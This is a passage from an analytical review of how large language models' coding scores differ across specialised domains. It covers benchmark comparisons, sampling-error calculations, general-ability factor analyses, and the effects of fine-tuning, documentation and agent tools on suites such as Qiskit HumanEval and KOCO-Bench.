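The simplest way to measure a domain gap is to compare average scores on two benchmarks. GPT-4o solved 20.2% of DSCodeBench when leading models solved about 90% of HumanEval. Any of the explanations above could account for the 70-point difference, because the two benchmarks differ in all these ways. GPT-4o also solved 45.1% of DS-1000, whose seven libraries all appear in DSCodeBench, so the size of its data science gap depends on which suite a researcher picks.

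A researcher can instead pose each problem in two forms, as ParEval does. GPT-4 solved 76% of ParEval's serial prompts and 38% of its parallel ones. Differences in prompt length or the basic problem can't explain that gap, although the parallel form may need a harder algorithm. Changing only the library isolates its effect. Gemini-3-Pro passed 72% of ParEval's problems with OpenMP and 23% with the less common ParlayLib.

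Suites such as DomainEval compare scores across domains. DomainEval's average scores range from 82.4% in computation to 33.1% in cryptography. The models, prompt layout and scoring rules are the same in every domain, and differences in length are easy to check, but the tasks may still be harder in one domain than in another.

Comparing model rankings avoids that problem. Hard tasks lower every model's score, so they can't easily explain why StarCoder and Codex-Cushman tied on HumanEval while StarCoder led by 7.9 points on DS-1000. Contamination could explain such a difference if only one of the models had trained on the tasks. A harness that mishandles one model's replies could also explain one, and this may have happened to Claude Opus 4.5 on ParEval.

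The last measure is how much a model's score rises when it receives domain knowledge or context. DomainCodeBench scores rose from about 38 to 53 when the prompt included relevant functions and similar code. The tasks were the same, so their difficulty can't have caused the rise. However, the extra material can give away part of the answer, and here some of it came from the reference solution.

The table shows which explanations each measure rules out.

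| Measure | Harder tasks | Longer prompts | Faulty tests | Contamination | Unfamiliar library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two averages side by side | No | No | No | No | No |
| One problem in two forms | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Only if both forms use the same library |
| Spread across domains | No | If checked | No | No | No |
| Ranking of models | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Gain from supplied knowledge | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Tests it directly |

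### Sampling error

Chance can also produce a gap. Designers choose a limited number of tasks from the many they could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPT-4 solved 45% of BioCoder's 50 Java tasks, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. Codex-002 solved 43% of the 1,000 tasks in DS-1000, which gives about 1.6 points. The true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so the Java score could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 59%, and the DS-1000 score from 40% to 46%.

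The formula slightly overstates the error for BioCoder, where each score averages 20 attempts per task. Averaging removes most of the random variation between attempts, but it doesn't correct the score if the 50 tasks happen to be unusually easy.

The gap between two domains' scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores are uncertain. If each domain has 50 tasks and a score near 45%, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the gap has a standard error of √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points. A gap of less than 20 points could then easily be chance.

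Two models that attempt the same tasks are easier to compare, because only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If one model solves b tasks that the other misses, and misses c tasks that the other solves, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that, on 50 tasks, the first model solves 6 that the second fails, and the second solves 2 that the first fails. The first model then leads by 8 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 points, compared with 10 if the models had attempted different tasks. Even with the smaller standard error, this lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

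### Why related tasks count for less

Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. The 1,000 tasks in DS-1000 come from 451 Stack Overflow questions, and a model that solves one version of a question is more likely to solve the others. A common correction replaces n with a smaller effective number of tasks:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the average number of tasks per question, about 2.2 in DS-1000, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two tasks from the same question. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 tasks give the same precision as about 620 independent ones, and the error rises from 1.6 points to 2.0. If ρ is 1, they give the same precision as only 451.

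The effect is larger in ParEval, whose 360 parallel prompts come from 60 problems. GPT-4's score of 38% has a standard error of 2.6 points if the prompts are independent, 4.8 if ρ is 0.5 and 6.3 if ρ is 1. GPT-4's 38-point gap between serial and parallel code is several times the largest of these errors, and it is more reliable because both sides use the same problems.

### The case for one general ability

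Some researchers argue that domain gaps matter little for comparing models, because one general ability explains most of the differences between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The usual evidence comes from principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted average of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. This average is the first component. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains

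share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

of the variation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. With 15 benchmarks, a uniform correlation of 0.73 would give a share of (1 + 14 × 0.73) / 15, or 75%. With no correlation at all, the share would be about 7% for 15 benchmarks but 20% for five, so a high share means less when it comes from a small set.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the method to the index's data, limited to benchmarks from 2023 onwards, and found that the first component explains about half of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found nearly 80% for 77 open models not trained to follow instructions. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, with up to three components larger than chance would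 produce.

The next table includes four other analyses. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five benchmarks, including HumanEval. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten standard benchmarks, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) used 12 tests. For *Messier* (2026), Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues combined the published results of 24 agent benchmarks with their own runs on six more.

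| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, by group of benchmarks | 55 | 5 groups | 54.8% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, by single benchmark | 162–169 | 9–28 | 25.0–33.5% |

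The range from 25% to 90% is partly due to differences in method. Many models lack scores on many benchmarks, so researchers have to fill in the missing scores or leave them out. Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models, which probably strengthens the general pattern. Krsteski and colleagues used the benchmark's average instead, which weakens it.

Release dates also make any two benchmarks agree, because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. He reports a drop to 64% among models released since September 2024, but that figure is based on four models.

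### What is left for coding and science

Krakauer's second component, which explains about 7% of the variation, has HumanEval and school arithmetic at one end and difficult science and mathematics questions at the other. After removing the first component, he found a correlation of −0.68 between HumanEval and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models that do better on HumanEval than their general level predicts therefore tend to do worse than predicted on GPQA.

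Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as specialisation beneath the general ability, but some of them come from the arithmetic. After the first component is removed, each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero, so a model that scores above zero on one benchmark must score below zero on at least one other. This alone gives an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24. The correlation of −0.68 between coding and science is much stronger, although it comes from only 19 models.

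Epoch AI's second component separates Claude models, which did well at agent tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, from several OpenAI models. The component was only borderline significant.

Not every analysis finds a single factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, for reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general factor alone (0.95 against 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). None of the leaderboard's benchmarks tests coding, so the study doesn't show how distinct coding skill is from general ability.

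Epoch AI's article offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability, so that any improvement helps everywhere, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if the second explanation is right, models will improve in a small field such as bioinformatics only if someone works on it.

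### Same order, lower scores

Domain gaps can be large even when one general factor dominates, because principal component analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average score. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on a general benchmark and 30%, 20% and 10% on a specialised suite. The correlation is perfect and one component explains all of the variation, yet every model scores 60 points lower on the specialised suite.

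The general factor is therefore relevant to how models rank, but not to how well they perform. Someone choosing between two models can often rely on a general ranking, but a laboratory deciding whether to trust a model's analysis needs the model's score in the laboratory's field.

ParEval and DomainCodeBench agree with HumanEval about as well as ordinary benchmarks agree with one another. The rank correlation with HumanEval was 0.75 for ParEval's parallel prompts, and the median across DomainCodeBench's domains was 0.78. Both are close to Epoch AI's figure of 0.73 for ordinary benchmarks. Similar models can still change places from one suite to another. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may disagree more when they cover models with a narrow range of release dates, as is usually the case for someone choosing among current models.

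Absolute scores depend heavily on the scoring rule, but rankings may not. Krsteski and colleagues ran five agents on a set of legal tasks that each have dozens of checks. The agents succeeded in 0.17% of attempts under the official rule, which requires every check to pass, but passed 29.27% of checks on average. The agents ranked in nearly the same order under both measures (rank correlation 0.975).

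### Uneven progress in Messier

Messier, released in July 2026, also shows how much scores differ between kinds of work. For each task, Krsteski and colleagues took the best agent's success rate, then averaged these rates over tasks and benchmarks. The last column shows how many agents had attempted each benchmark.

| Group | Benchmarks | Best score, 2026 | Agents per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
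| Function calling (choosing and using tools) | 2 | 0.97 | 108 |
| Programming | 8 | 0.80 | 5–192 |
| Web and desktop navigation | 4 | 0.71 | 5–82 |
| Research and reasoning | 9 | 0.68 | 5–84 |
| Office and professional work | 7 | 0.57 | 5–18 |

Programming improved most, by 0.63 since 2024. Professional work scored lowest, and Krsteski and colleagues conclude that it remains difficult for agents.

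The last column gives another reason for the order. The best result on each task can come from a different agent, so a benchmark that many agents have attempted gets a higher score. If every agent solved a random 20% of tasks, five agents would together solve 67% and 20 agents would solve 99%. The effect is smaller in practice because real agents tend to solve the same easy tasks, but it favours programming over professional work. Also, three of the seven professional benchmarks have results only from the five models that Krsteski and colleagues ran, the newest of which is from 2025.

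Messier has no separate group for bioinformatics or parallel computing, and it puts DABStep, a data analysis benchmark, under professional work. It is better evidence for the general claim that progress is uneven than for any claim about a particular scientific field.

### Quantum code and the value of a stronger model

If missing knowledge causes a domain gap, supplying the knowledge should close it. Qiskit HumanEval allows a direct test. It copies HumanEval's format, but its tasks require Qiskit, a Python library for programming quantum computers. One of the easiest is to write a function that returns a quantum circuit of a given size.

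Novo, Bastidas-Jossa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Quantum Code Generation*, reproduce these earlier results by Dupuis and colleagues:

| Model | HumanEval | Qiskit HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, trained to follow instructions | 68.9% | 35.6% |
| CodeLlama-34B, Python version | 52.4% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B, base version | 49.4% | 39.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.1% | 37.6% |
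| Granite-20B | 38.4% | 20.8% |
| Granite-20B, fine-tuned on Qiskit | 36.6% | 46.5% |

Fine-tuning more than doubled Granite's Qiskit score, while its HumanEval score fell by three problems. Training DeepSeek-Coder to follow instructions raised its HumanEval score by 19.5 points and lowered its Qiskit score by 4. The large gains are well outside sampling error, so either the general or the domain score can rise without the other, at least in models of that generation.

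Novo and colleagues then tested 15 newer general models on 151 Qiskit tasks. Without any help, 12 scored above the fine-tuned Granite's 46.5%, while GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 69.5%. The comparison is approximate because the earlier percentages are consistent with a set of 101 tasks rather than 151.

Adding relevant Qiskit documentation and source code to the prompt changed scores by less than 5 points in either direction, with a standard error of about 4. Five of the six OpenAI models improved, compared with three of the nine others. Novo and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may use documentation better, but they chose the search settings by testing them on OpenAI models.

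Every model scored higher when it could repair its own code. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 68.9% to 85.4% with up to five repairs. The scores with repair overestimate what a user would get, because the model had up to six attempts and the error messages came from the benchmark's own tests, which sometimes let the model see what the tests expected.

On Qiskit, using a stronger general model closed more of the gap than fine-tuning an older one or supplying documentation. Years of public Qiskit code were available for training the newer models, and some of these models may have been trained on the benchmark, which is also public.

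### KOCO-Bench and software too new to know

*KOCO-BENCH* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses recent frameworks (toolkits that developers build programs on), mostly from 2024 onwards, because models had had less chance to learn them. The coding tasks cover 131 functions from projects that use these frameworks, in four AI-related domains. Each framework comes with the documentation, source code and examples that a new developer would study.

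Without that material, Kimi-K2 scored highest of the ten models, averaging 8.9% across the domains. Models of this kind score above 90% on HumanEval. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a much smaller and older model, scored 7.5%, so general coding ability alone made almost no difference. The table shows how models scored with the material.

| Model | How it received the material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Not at all | 7.5% |
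| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Fine-tuning on the raw files | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Fine-tuning on descriptions paired with code | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Relevant excerpts in the prompt | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not at all | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | As an agent in OpenHands | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | As an agent in SWE-agent | 18.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | As an agent in Claude Code | 34.2% |

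Neither fine-tuning nor excerpts changed the small model's coding score by more than the sampling error. Both helped it answer multiple-choice questions about other frameworks, and excerpts raised its accuracy on them from 19.6% to 30.3%. Knowing facts about a framework is evidently easier than writing working code with it.

The agents could search the files and run their code, but this helped only with a strong model. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 5.2% by itself and slightly less in SWE-agent and OpenHands, where it often lost track of the task or repeated the same searches. Claude Code scored higher than the same model without tools, but used about 620,000 tokens per task compared with 1,760.

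The 34.2% is an equally weighted average of four domains, and it depends heavily on one of them. In that domain, software that looks up documents before answering, the score rose from 0% to 62.5%, and the percentages fit a set of only eight functions. Without it, Claude Code averages 24.8%. Jiang and colleagues did not run any agent without the framework's material, so the gain could come from that material, from running the code, or from both. Some tests check which functions a program calls and in what order, so they could reject a correct program written another way.

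The Qiskit and KOCO-Bench results are compatible. General models can learn a well-known library during ordinary training, but they need to find information about a new one themselves, and only strong models do this well.

### What the suites agree on

In suites from different fields, models call functions that don't exist when they use unfamiliar libraries. They did this with ParlayLib, the newer vector instructions in SimdBench and the specialised GPU libraries in CommBench. In KOCO-Bench, wrong function names or arguments caused about a third of failures. The invented names usually look plausible, which suggests that the models have learned a library's style but not its contents.

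Running code and reading the errors also raises scores across the suites, sometimes by more than any added domain knowledge. It did so on Qiskit, in CommBench and probably in the recent BioCoder results.

The suites also broadly agree that models that are much stronger in general are usually stronger in each field too, and GPT-4's tie with GPT-3.5 on ParEval is unusual. Differences of a few points on a general benchmark predict very little about performance in a field.

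### Where the suites conflict

The suites give different results on which parts of a field are hard: DS-1000 and DSCodeBench differ on Matplotlib, and BigCodeBench and DomainEval on cryptography. Each pair uses the same label for different kinds of task, so the label is a poor guide to what a model can do.

The suites also give different results on whether extra context helps. DomainCodeBench scores rose when models saw more of a project's code, while GPT-4's BioCoder scores rose when Tang and colleagues removed most of the context. The relevance of the context probably explains the difference. In the quantum study, four retrieved excerpts worked better than ten or more, and a larger collection of source code gave worse results than Qiskit's core code alone.

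The evidence on fine-tuning conflicts most. Fine-tuning added about 26 points to Granite's Qiskit score, but HPC-Coder-V2 led a comparable general model by only 2.9 points on ParEval's parallel prompts, and the small model in KOCO-Bench gained almost nothing. Granite was trained on curated Qiskit code, HPC-Coder-V2 on problems written by other models, and the KOCO-Bench model mostly on raw files. No study has yet fine-tuned one model in several fields with the same amount and kind of data, so it is unclear whether some domains are harder to teach or some of these experiments used better training data.
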